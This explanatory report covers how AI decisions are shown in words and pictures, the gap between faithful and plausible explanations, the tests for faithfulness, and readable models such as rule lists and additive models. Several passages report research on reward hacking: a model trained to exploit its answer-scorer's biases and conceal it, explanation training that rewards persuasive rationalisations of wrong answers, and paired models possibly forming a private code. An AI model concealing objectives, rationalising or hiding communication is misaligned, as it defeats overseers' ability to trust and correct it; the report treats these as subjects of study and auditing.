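# Explaining AI Decisions in Words and Pictures, and What Is Lost in Translation

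## What does it mean to show an AI decision in words or pictures?

Explaining an AI decision means showing a person how a computer system arrived at an output, such as refusing a loan or naming the bird in a photograph. The explanation is a display that people read or look at, such as a sentence, table, chart, diagram or heat map (a picture whose colours show how much each part of the input mattered).

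An AI decision usually comes from a model, a procedure that turns an input into an output and that a computer has fitted to past examples. Some models are as small as a list of three rules, but a neural network is usually far larger. It consists of layers, and each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), combines the results and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers change with the input, and researchers call each one an activation. A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. A large network is opaque in the sense that nobody can follow a decision through its billions of numbers, even though its owner can print out every weight and activation.

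Suppose a lender gives 30 points for a year without missed payments, 20 for a monthly income above €2,000 and 10 for a bank account older than five years, and lends to anyone with at least 40. An applicant who meets the income and account conditions but recently missed a payment gets 30 points and no loan. The lender can show this decision as the scoring rule itself, or as a chart in which a bar of 20 with a bar of 10 on top stops short of a line at 40. It can also write, "We refused because you missed a payment last year; without that you would have had 60 points and the loan." All three explanations come directly from the points, so anyone can check them by redoing the sum.

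### Deciding and describing

Those displays are exact unless somebody copies them wrongly, because the points themselves determine the decision. A model of this kind is readable, meaning that a person can work out its output from its written or drawn form. Suppose the lender replaces the points with a neural network that takes in several hundred facts about each applicant, but keeps sending the same sentence about the missed payment. The sentence may still be right, or it may be that the missed payment hardly mattered and the applicant's postcode did. The applicant can't tell, because the network makes the decision and some other process produces the sentence. When a model is opaque like this, the words or pictures only describe it, and the description can be false.

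Readable scores are already in commercial use. In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, cut the basis of its consumer score from about 250 data attributes to twelve criteria, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. SCHUFA says each criterion carries points that people can add up themselves to get a score from 100 to 999. But a customer who does so can't be sure that this score affected a bank's decision. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25 percent of companies have moved to it from the older industry scores, so the bank may well have refused the customer based on a different score.

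A readable explanation of a decision is exact only if it is the procedure the system ran to make that decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism in many language-processing networks that assigns a number to each word of the input. Researchers had treated those numbers as a readable account of what the network relied on, until several studies cast doubt on it.

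### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg call a display faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. People tend to confuse these two qualities, but a display can be convincing without showing how the model made its decision.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with written explanations of decisions about images, points out that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. Conversely, a faithful explanation can leave out the reasons a person wants. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score. One came from a person whose rating had dropped to "good" although they could see no change in their finances, and who found this neither transparent nor justified. That person may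 have been able to see all the arithmetic, but it shows how the points add up without explaining why SCHUFA chose those points.

Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that the worst explanations are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that asking people to rate explanations can't prevent this mistake, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need one.

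Even if people make better decisions with an explanation than without it, the explanation may not reflect how the system works. In one thought experiment, a system highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. This case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

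An explanation has to be understandable to be useful. A printout of every weight in a network is perfectly faithful but useless to a loan applicant. Being easy to understand is different from being plausible, which means being persuasive. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) emphasizes that the person asking wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct, even when it was. The paper concludes that building systems to pursue plausibility is an ethical issue.

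Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A short account of a large network has to leave things out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every such account to be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. Researchers can test faithfulness only indirectly, using measures that rest on different assumptions, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats it as an open problem.

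### Reasons for a bird

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that explained its decisions in English. They started with a neural network that identified the species of a bird in a photograph, with 84% accuracy over 200 North American species, and added a second network that wrote a caption. For a western grebe, the caption mentioned a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. An ordinary caption might have mentioned only the white neck and black back, which would also fit a Laysan albatross, and left out the red eye that distinguishes the two.

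The caption network received the activation from just before the classifier's output and the species name that the classifier had chosen. It learned from descriptions of the bird photographs, five for each, written by people who had not been asked why a picture belonged to one species rather than another. Training scored each caption on how well it matched the human sentences and on a reward, *p(C | w)*, the probability that a further network, given only the caption *w*, assigned to the correct species *C*. "A white bird with grey wings" gets a low reward because it fits many species, while a caption describing an all-black bird with a bright red eye gets a higher one because that combination points to a bronzed cowbird.

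Neither count measures how the classifier used the photograph. If the classifier had recognised grebes by the water around them, the caption about the red eye would have scored just as well, because it correctly describes the bird and the species, even though it would have been wrong about how the classifier made its decision.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" systems, which explain how a model arrives at its output, from "justification" systems, which explain how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who do not know computer vision. They also ran a small test in which they kept the photograph the same but gave the caption network the wrong species name, and found that some of the reasons came from the name. Given a picture of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", the network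 described a red belly and a blue head, colours that were not in the picture. The picture also affected the description, since a Baltimore oriole with the same wrong label came out red and yellow, close to its real yellow-orange. The test covered only three species, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs.

Two experienced bird watchers looked at 91 photographs and ranked five kinds of caption by how well each explained the classification. The full system did best, with a mean rank of 2.78 on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. A version that received only the species name, and so produced the same sentence for every bird of a species, came second at 2.92. The gaps are small, but if a caption written without the photograph can come second, this kind of ranking measures plausibility and can't show much about what the classifier did with the photograph.

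*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats these bird captions as a promising idea with a serious fault. The paper surveys research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Critch and Krueger want developers to understand a powerful system well enough to tell whether it is safe before putting it to use. Language appeals to them because it is in principle "infinitely expressive". Unlike a heat map, which marks places in a picture, a sentence can state a rule and its exceptions. But they object that the captions are "rationalizations" after the fact, which do not always correspond to the procedure the system followed. They write that the goal should be "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them".

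Critch and Krueger warn that rewarding a system for any explanation that convinces people in effect trains it to deceive them when it is wrong. If a decision is correct, a true account of it may also be the convincing one, and the training does no harm. But a true account of a mistaken decision would expose the mistake and go unrewarded, while a good story in favour of the wrong answer would be rewarded. This can happen without the system having any wish to deceive.

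They argue this without offering an experiment. The reward in the bird study also differs slightly from the one they fear, since it depended on whether another network could guess the species, not on whether a person believed the explanation. Still, the painted bunting test fits their worry, because the caption network supplied evidence for a wrong answer after being given it. The expressiveness that makes language attractive also makes it possible to state false reasons as well as true ones. The same worry has since been raised about language models, which also write out their own reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

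### What people can ask for

Developers want displays that help them find faults they can repair. The bank or hospital that operates a system needs to know when to overrule it, and an auditor checks whether it follows the rules. The person affected by a decision wants to know why it went against them and whether they can contest it. One display will rarely serve all of these people. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, point out that these audiences differ in expertise, and that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust. They argue that an explanation should suit its audience, relate to what the user has seen the system do, and be honest.

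European Union law has become fairly specific about what people affected by automated decisions must be told, through a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The court in Vienna saw clear indications that this information did not match the facts, since the profiling behind the refusal had reached the opposite result.

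In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An expert in Vienna had wanted the firm to hand over its mathematical formula, among other things. The judges held that the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. Since the judges specified a "complex" formula, a short table of points that people can add up might well pass. A firm can't avoid giving an explanation by arguing that its system is too complicated.

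The judges said it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The loan sentence above, with its 60 points, does this. A firm can produce such a statement even for an opaque model by changing the input and running the model again. The statement will be true of that change, but it won't explain the model's inner workings. It is less clear whether it also covers the "procedure". The English text of the judgment requires that the person can understand which of her data the firm used, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how".

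A firm cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming trade secrets. It must show the material it claims is secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled the same way on 21 October 2026 in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the bureau must explain how it weighs each type of data. This duty applies when a decision about a contract depended heavily on the score. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* adds that if a contract is refused soon after SCHUFA passes on a score, the refusal is now presumed to have depended heavily on that score.

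In the terms used above, "actually applied" requires faithfulness, and "intelligible" requires that the person can follow the result. The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to check that the decision really rested on it, but the ruling does not expressly require this. CK had grounds for suspicion because the operator had refused her despite a good score. If the firm had sent her a poor score and a believable reason for it, she would have had nothing to check it against.

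## How can one test whether a display is true to the system?

A customer like CK sees one decision and one explanation, which is too little to test whether the explanation is faithful. Someone who can run the model again, or look at its activations, has more evidence. Researchers mainly use five tests. They compare the display's outputs with the model's, ask an observer to predict the model's behaviour from the display, change something inside the model, rebuild the model's internal state from the display, or try the explanation method on a system whose workings they already know. These tests check different things, so a display can pass one and fail another.

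### Agreement of outputs

Some displays can make decisions themselves. The lender with the neural network could train a short list of rules on the network's past decisions and show the rules to applicants. Researchers call such a readable imitation of an opaque model a surrogate. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, stress that a surrogate is distinct from the original model, so one has to measure how closely it imitates the original.

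The usual measure is the agreement rate, often called fidelity, which is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model. For *N* cases, an opaque model *B* and a surrogate *E*, the formula is:

agreement rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*B*(*xᵢ*) = *E*(*xᵢ*)]

The bracket counts as 1 when the two outputs for case *xᵢ* match and as 0 when they differ.

Suppose a model approves 900 of 1,000 loan applicants and refuses 100. A surrogate agrees with it on 890 of the approvals and 60 of the refusals, so the agreement rate is (890 + 60) / 1,000, or 95%. A surrogate that approved everybody would score 90%. The people most likely to want an explanation are those the model refused, but the surrogate approves 40 of those 100. It cannot explain their refusals, because under its rules they would have got the loan.

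Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that averages hide this kind of failure in real data too. They tested surrogates and similar methods on four data sets, with predictions such as whether a law student would pass the bar exam or a patient would die in intensive care. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups of different sex or race, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. One of their measures is the gap between average fidelity and fidelity for the worst-served group. If we treat the refused applicants as a group, that gap is 95 − 60 = 35 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues measure each rule's fidelity on the cases it covers, which would help a refused applicant judge the rule that applies to them.

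Even an agreement rate of 100% doesn't show that the surrogate works like the model. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Craver, who points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce human multiplication, although most humans don't multiply that way. In the loan case, if everyone in the data from one postcode has a low income and nobody else does, the model could refuse people because of their postcode and the surrogate because of their income, and the two would agree about every past applicant. A refused applicant who trusts the surrogate and then gets a pay rise will expect a loan, but the model will refuse them again.

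Jacovi and Goldberg trace the agreement test to an assumption behind much published work, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Passing the test proves little, because different reasoning can produce the same predictions on all the data at hand, as in the postcode example. A disagreement is stronger evidence that the surrogate reasons differently, because one that followed the model's procedure would give the same output.

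A single disagreement shouldn't disqualify a surrogate. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every simplified account to fail somewhere, so they consider it unproductive to keep publishing counterexamples. They want researchers to grade how faithful an account is instead, for individual cases if necessary. The loan surrogate matches 98.9% of approvals and 60% of refusals. It may be faithful enough to describe whom the lender accepts, but others and I would object if the lender used it to explain refusals.

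### Prediction by an observer

A sentence or a heat map can't make decisions, so someone has to make them on its behalf. In the prediction test, an observer who can't run the model uses the display to forecast what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply it to the explanations that language models write of their own answers:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
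2. The researchers pick similar patients from real data, who differ from the original in at most two respects.
3. An observer, here another language model, sees the original case and answer and predicts the model's answer for a new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers run the model on the new patient and score both predictions.

The accuracy without the explanation matters because an observer can often guess well anyway. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

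normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative number means it misled the observer. In the loan case, an observer who always guesses "approved" is right 90% of the time, and one who follows the surrogate is right 95% of the time, so the normalized gain is only 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5.

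A pass shows that the display contains usable information about the model's behaviour on cases like those in the test, but not where that information comes from. The surrogate that gives income as the reason would pass as long as the new applicants came from the same data, in which income and postcode always go together.

The choice of new cases can also spoil the test. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. An observer who must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Another worry is that any sensible explanation might help the observer, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation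 with one by a different model that had given the same answer, and found that the models' own explanations still helped somewhat more.

### Intervention

Unlike the previous two tests, an intervention works inside the model. Researchers change an internal part and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use as their benchmark an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A diagram of its internal features (directions among the activations that seem to represent concepts) suggested that it arrived at "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the diagram had been wrong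 about the Texas step, this swap should not have worked.

Passing the test is good evidence that the part in question helps produce the output in the way the explanation describes, at least for the inputs tested. But other explanations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two middle layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same result for every possible input, but they use different steps.

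The researchers looked for units in the network that might carry out the intermediate steps of two candidate procedures. They changed a step in the procedure and the matching units in the network, then compared the outputs. A score of 1 means that the outputs matched after every such change. In this one network, 159 ways of matching steps to units scored 1, including some for each procedure. Checking only whether the outputs agreed ruled out even fewer explanations. The researchers found 85 different sub-networks that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and on average about 536 ways to interpret each one as a series of logical steps.

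Larger networks had more rival explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complicated. The intervention test is then worthless, because any algorithm would pass it. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which use weighted sums. This makes the test informative again, but only if networks really do store concepts linearly.

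A simpler test than intervening on the system itself is to change its input. If a heat map marks certain words as important, researchers erase those words and see whether the decision changes. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, this test relies on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. That assumption is often false. If a lender accepts anyone with either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has both, erasing either one alone doesn't change the decision, although the decision depends on the two together.

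### Reconstruction

A sentence about an activation compresses a long list of numbers into a few words. To see whether the words have kept enough, one can try to rebuild the numbers from them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Its score is the fraction of variance explained:

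FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, *h̄* is the average activation over the test set, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. If predicting the average every time gives a mean squared error of 10 and rebuilding from the text gives 3, the score is 0.7.

A high score shows that the text is enough to tell roughly which activation it came from. Šekrst and Geld argue that it can't show whether the text correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false claim would lower the score only as far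 as the new wording moved the rebuilt activation away from the original. One could test the claim by altering the state, since the claim implies that this would change the model's answer.

The test is also weak because the second language model is part of the method it is supposed to check, and its success is the reward that trains the first model. If a translator and a close colleague both use "cow" for horses, the colleague's back-translation will match the original even though the English version is wrong. Šekrst and Geld point out that the two models could in principle develop a private code that no person can read. The NLA's developers added a penalty that keeps the writing close to ordinary English, and they found little evidence of hidden codes when they paraphrased the text, but text in ordinary English can still be false.

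The same problem arises whenever a check shares parts with the method. A surrogate will look better on the applicants it learned from than on new ones, and the network that rewarded the bird captions would hardly be an independent test of them. Šekrst and Geld want a check that the explanation can fail and that the method's training could not have adapted to. The Dallas experiment largely meets this standard because, although its features came from a substitute model built to imitate the original, the original model gave the answer "Sacramento".

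### Systems with known workings

An explanation method is easier to judge when the right answer is already known, as it is with the lender's table at the start of this report, which gives 30, 20 and 10 points for three conditions. One could hide the table, apply the method to the scoring system as if it were an opaque model, and check whether the display gives the three conditions their proper weight.

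This is harder for neural networks, because training specifies what a network should output but not how it should compute it. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes using tasks built from explicit rules, so that researchers know the causal structure a good explanation should follow. They would then remove the steps that an explanation cites and check whether the model becomes less confident. But the network may not follow the task's structure. Méloux and colleagues knew exactly what their networks computed and still could not tell which procedure the networks used.

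Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model they have deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. Šekrst and Geld describe a language model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors who don't know the objective then try to find it with the explanation method. If they succeed, the method can reveal at least one real hidden objective. It might not reveal one that arose by accident, and with an ordinary commercial model, researchers have no known objective to check their findings against. Šekrst and Geld note that people most want such methods to work on ordinary commercial models.

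### Is predicting behaviour enough?

Mayne and colleagues hold that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. In their view, people mainly use explanations to understand how a model behaves around a given case. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the prediction test with people as well as language models. It more cautiously treats predictability as a special case of faithfulness and uses it to measure how useful an explanation is.

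Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of a model's outputs cannot establish whether its explanations are faithful. Such tests, they argue, measure whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A language model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the answer and explanation could match simply because training rewarded matching text. They say the same limit applies to their own measure, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. In their view, testing faithfulness requires looking inside the model, and even then it is unclear how far the two processes can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

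*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that an explanation can contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still leave out a hint in the question that influenced that answer. Someone who cares about prediction may call this explanation incomplete, while someone who wants to know what caused the answer may call it unfaithful.

I find the objection to prediction convincing within limits, but looking inside a model doesn't fully satisfy the mechanists either. In one tiny network, many rival procedures passed the intervention test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model.

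For an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would get them the loan, a reliable prediction is probably enough. An auditor who suspects that the lender uses postcodes needs to know what the model responds to, including in cases where postcode and income don't follow their usual pattern. A developer worried about rare but dangerous behaviour needs to know this too. Mayne and colleagues say that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

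## Which AI methods can be read directly as rules, scores or charts?

With a readable model, the display is the model itself, so nobody has to test whether the two match. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) gives four examples of models that people can inspect directly: decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and generalised additive models. People mostly use them on tables with a row for each case and a column for each input variable, such as age or income.

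### One loan decision in four forms

The lender at the start of this report uses a scoring system in which an applicant needs 40 points for a loan. The same policy can also be drawn as a decision tree, a flowchart with one question at each step. The first question is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If so, the lender refuses the loan, because the other two conditions add at most 30 points. If not, the next question is about income, and the lender approves anyone with an income above €2,000. For everyone else, the last question is about the age of their account.

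Written out as a rule list, the policy looks like this:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if their income is above €2,000, lend.
3. Otherwise, if their account is older than five years, lend.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The reader of a rule list starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) notes that any decision tree can be converted into a rule list, and vice versa. The list is often shorter than the tree, according to *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019).

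All of these displays are exact, but they make different things easy to see. The tree shows at once that a missed payment rules out a loan, while a reader would have to work that out from the table of points. The points show how close a refused applicant came to approval.

Usually a computer derives the rules or points from past cases. Most tree-building programs pick the question that best separates the yes cases from the no cases, then do the same within each branch. This is fast, but it can miss a better tree whose first question separates the cases less well.

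A points score can be made by simplifying a larger model. Angelino and colleagues describe a score that Goel and colleagues derived from New York police records to predict whether a search would turn up an illegal weapon. Goel and colleagues started with 7,705 variables, reduced them to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights to whole numbers. A suspicious object counts 3 points, a suspicious bulge 1, and sights or sounds of criminal activity 1. An officer adds the points and compares the total with a threshold. If the threshold is 3, only the suspicious object affects the result, because the other two factors add up to only 2.

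A generalised additive model uses curves where a scoring system uses fixed points. For input variables *x₁* to *xₖ*, it computes

*F*(*x*) = *β₀* + *f₁*(*x₁*) + *f₂*(*x₂*) + … + *fₖ*(*xₖ*)

Here *β₀* is a starting value, and each curve *fⱼ* turns one variable into a contribution to the total. In the lender's scoring system, the curve for income is a single step, at 0 up to €2,000 and at 20 above it. A fitted curve might rise gradually, so that €1,990 and €2,010 contribute nearly the same amount. The computer can build each curve as a weighted sum of simple fixed shapes, with a penalty for roughness (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*).

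Each contribution depends on only one variable, so a chart of the curve shows everything the model does with that variable. To work out a prediction, a person reads one height off each chart and adds the heights. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total *F* is usually the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*F*)). A contribution of 0.7 then roughly doubles the odds, whatever the other variables contribute.

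Many additive models also include terms for pairs of variables, *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*), because age, for example, may matter more for people with cancer. Each of these terms needs a coloured map or a contour plot instead of a curve. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a common model of this type.

### A rule list for predicting reoffending

Angelino and colleagues wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best short rule list. It minimises

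(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules)

With *λ* at 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by more than half a percentage point. The program extends partial lists one rule at a time and drops a partial list once it can show that no extension will beat the best complete list so far. When no partial lists remain, this proves that no list made from the available conditions scores better on the training data than the best one found, though another might do better on new cases.

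One of their examples uses records from Broward County in Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. CORELS produced this list for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
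3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

An invented defendant, Marco, is 22 and has three prior offences. He is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the list predicts that he will reoffend. The explanation in words is "because he is 22 and has three prior offences". With only one prior offence, he would have reached the last line and got a no. He would also have got a no at 24 with the same three offences, but a yes at 19 even with a clean record. Marco's lawyer can ask why the prediction should change to no when he turns 24, or why a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences gets a no.

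In ten rounds of testing on people not in the training data, CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between rounds. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and several other methods were not more accurate by a statistically significant margin. COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions, while the CORELS list needs age, sex and the number of prior offences.

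Both methods are still wrong about one defendant in three. Angelino and colleagues say justice data do not yet support highly accurate predictions, and they do not recommend using these particular lists. They also warn against basing policy on them, because the rules describe patterns in the data, not causes.

The list doesn't mention race, and none of the best lists did even when the researchers let CORELS use it. Yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this may be because Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records (4.4 crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). A reader couldn't find this disparity from the four lines alone, because it depends on who the defendants are.

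### The asthma curve

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) fitted an additive model with pair terms to hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A doctor could look at each of the model's 56 components separately. In the asthma component, a history of the disease lowered the predicted risk. Doctors would expect the opposite, since asthma affects the lungs.

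The model had learned a real pattern. Patients with asthma typically got prompt, intensive treatment for lung problems, so fewer of them died. The records did not include that treatment, so the model attributed the treatment's effect to asthma. Its predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care. But a hospital that used them to decide who could safely go home might send home patients with asthma, whose death rate was lower only because of the treatment they received in hospital.

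Once doctors can see the asthma term, they can set it to zero without changing the rest of the model. They can also redraw any curve by hand, or add a variable for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist and refit the model. Setting the term to zero doesn't measure asthma's true effect. The data contain little about people with asthma who went without prompt care, so doctors have to supply that knowledge themselves. An opaque network trained on the same records could learn the same pattern, but it would have no asthma curve where doctors could see it.

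Other charts are harder to interpret. In the chart for age, predicted risk rises steeply after 67, jumps at 86 and falls after 100. Perhaps doctors treat people in their late eighties less aggressively and make a special effort for those who reach 100. Someone would have to check this guess, because the chart doesn't show why the risk changes.

### Where reading stops

Readable models stop being readable when they get too large. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, asked in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* whether a system of 100,000 rules is still transparent in the way that one of 200 rules may be. Length is a particular problem in a rule list because each rule applies only to cases that none of the rules above it cover. The third CORELS rule, for example, seems to cover everyone with more than three prior offences, but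 it applies only to people the first two rules don't cover. To understand the fiftieth rule in a list, a reader would have to remember whom the previous 49 had excluded.

Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, asked people to work out and check the outputs of rule sets that differed in several kinds of complexity. Newly defined concepts slowed people down the most. For example, a lender might define "stable finances" as a high income plus an old account, and then use that phrase in other rules. Longer rule sets also slowed people down, while repeating the same variable in several rules mattered less. So shortening a rule list by inventing terms may make it harder to read.

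An additive model with 20 variables has 20 curves, but including every pair of variables adds 190 maps. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) objects that these maps can also be too jagged to interpret. He argues that people call these models "glass-box" because anyone can plot them, although practitioners often can't make sense of the plots or check them against what they know. His alternative allows only one simple bump-like shape for each pair. On six data sets, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

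Correlated variables can make even a small model's charts misleading. Suppose a lender's additive model includes both monthly and annual income, which always rise together, and a higher income should add 20 points. The model could give 20 to monthly income and 0 to annual income, or 10 to each, or 30 to one and −10 to the other. All three versions make the same predictions, but in the last one, a chart shows higher income counting against the applicant. That chart describes the model accurately, but it doesn't show that borrowers with higher incomes are riskier. Deleting a suspicious variable may not help, because a correlated variable can take over its role when the model is refitted.

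A curve may also extend into ranges with no data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found that some of their additive model's curves and maps had pronounced bends in such regions. They plot the number of training cases behind each curve so readers can see which parts are based on evidence.

A simple rule can explain little if one of its variables is opaque. The phone operator that refused CK a contract could have been following a single readable rule, "refuse if the credit firm says she is not creditworthy", but everything she wanted to know was inside the credit firm's assessment. MIRI similarly argues that a network of linked probabilities, though often considered transparent, may be no clearer than a large neural network if it has hundreds of nodes that correspond to no human concept.

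People may understand every word in a rule and still not know the reason for it. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules. When users asked why it was asking for a piece of information, it printed the rule it was working on. Clancey tried to teach medical students with these rules, as he describes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently, but MYCIN contained nothing about teeth. Without knowing that reason, a student had no basis for deciding to break the rule and accept stained teeth to save a child's life.

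Clancey also found unstated reasons behind the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. Its writers had put age first so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but the printed rule listed both as ordinary medical conditions. MYCIN's explanations were faithful, since it did follow those rules, but they didn't include the experts' reasons for writing the rules.

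### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many researchers have assumed that readable models predict less accurately. The MIRI post quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that rule systems, decision trees and linear models "are usually limited with respect to their predictive performance". The best-known reply is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Cynthia Rudin, one of the developers of CORELS. She calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". She argues that a smooth trade-off is unusual when the input variables are meaningful, and that believing in it leads researchers to give up on readable models without trying them.

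Vidal and Ferry give a reason to expect that she is often right. Many different models often predict almost equally well on the same data, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. When this happens, one of those models may well be readable. The Florida data are a good example, but a sceptic could call them an easy case, because when every method is wrong about a third of the time, the data may contain little that a more complex model could use.

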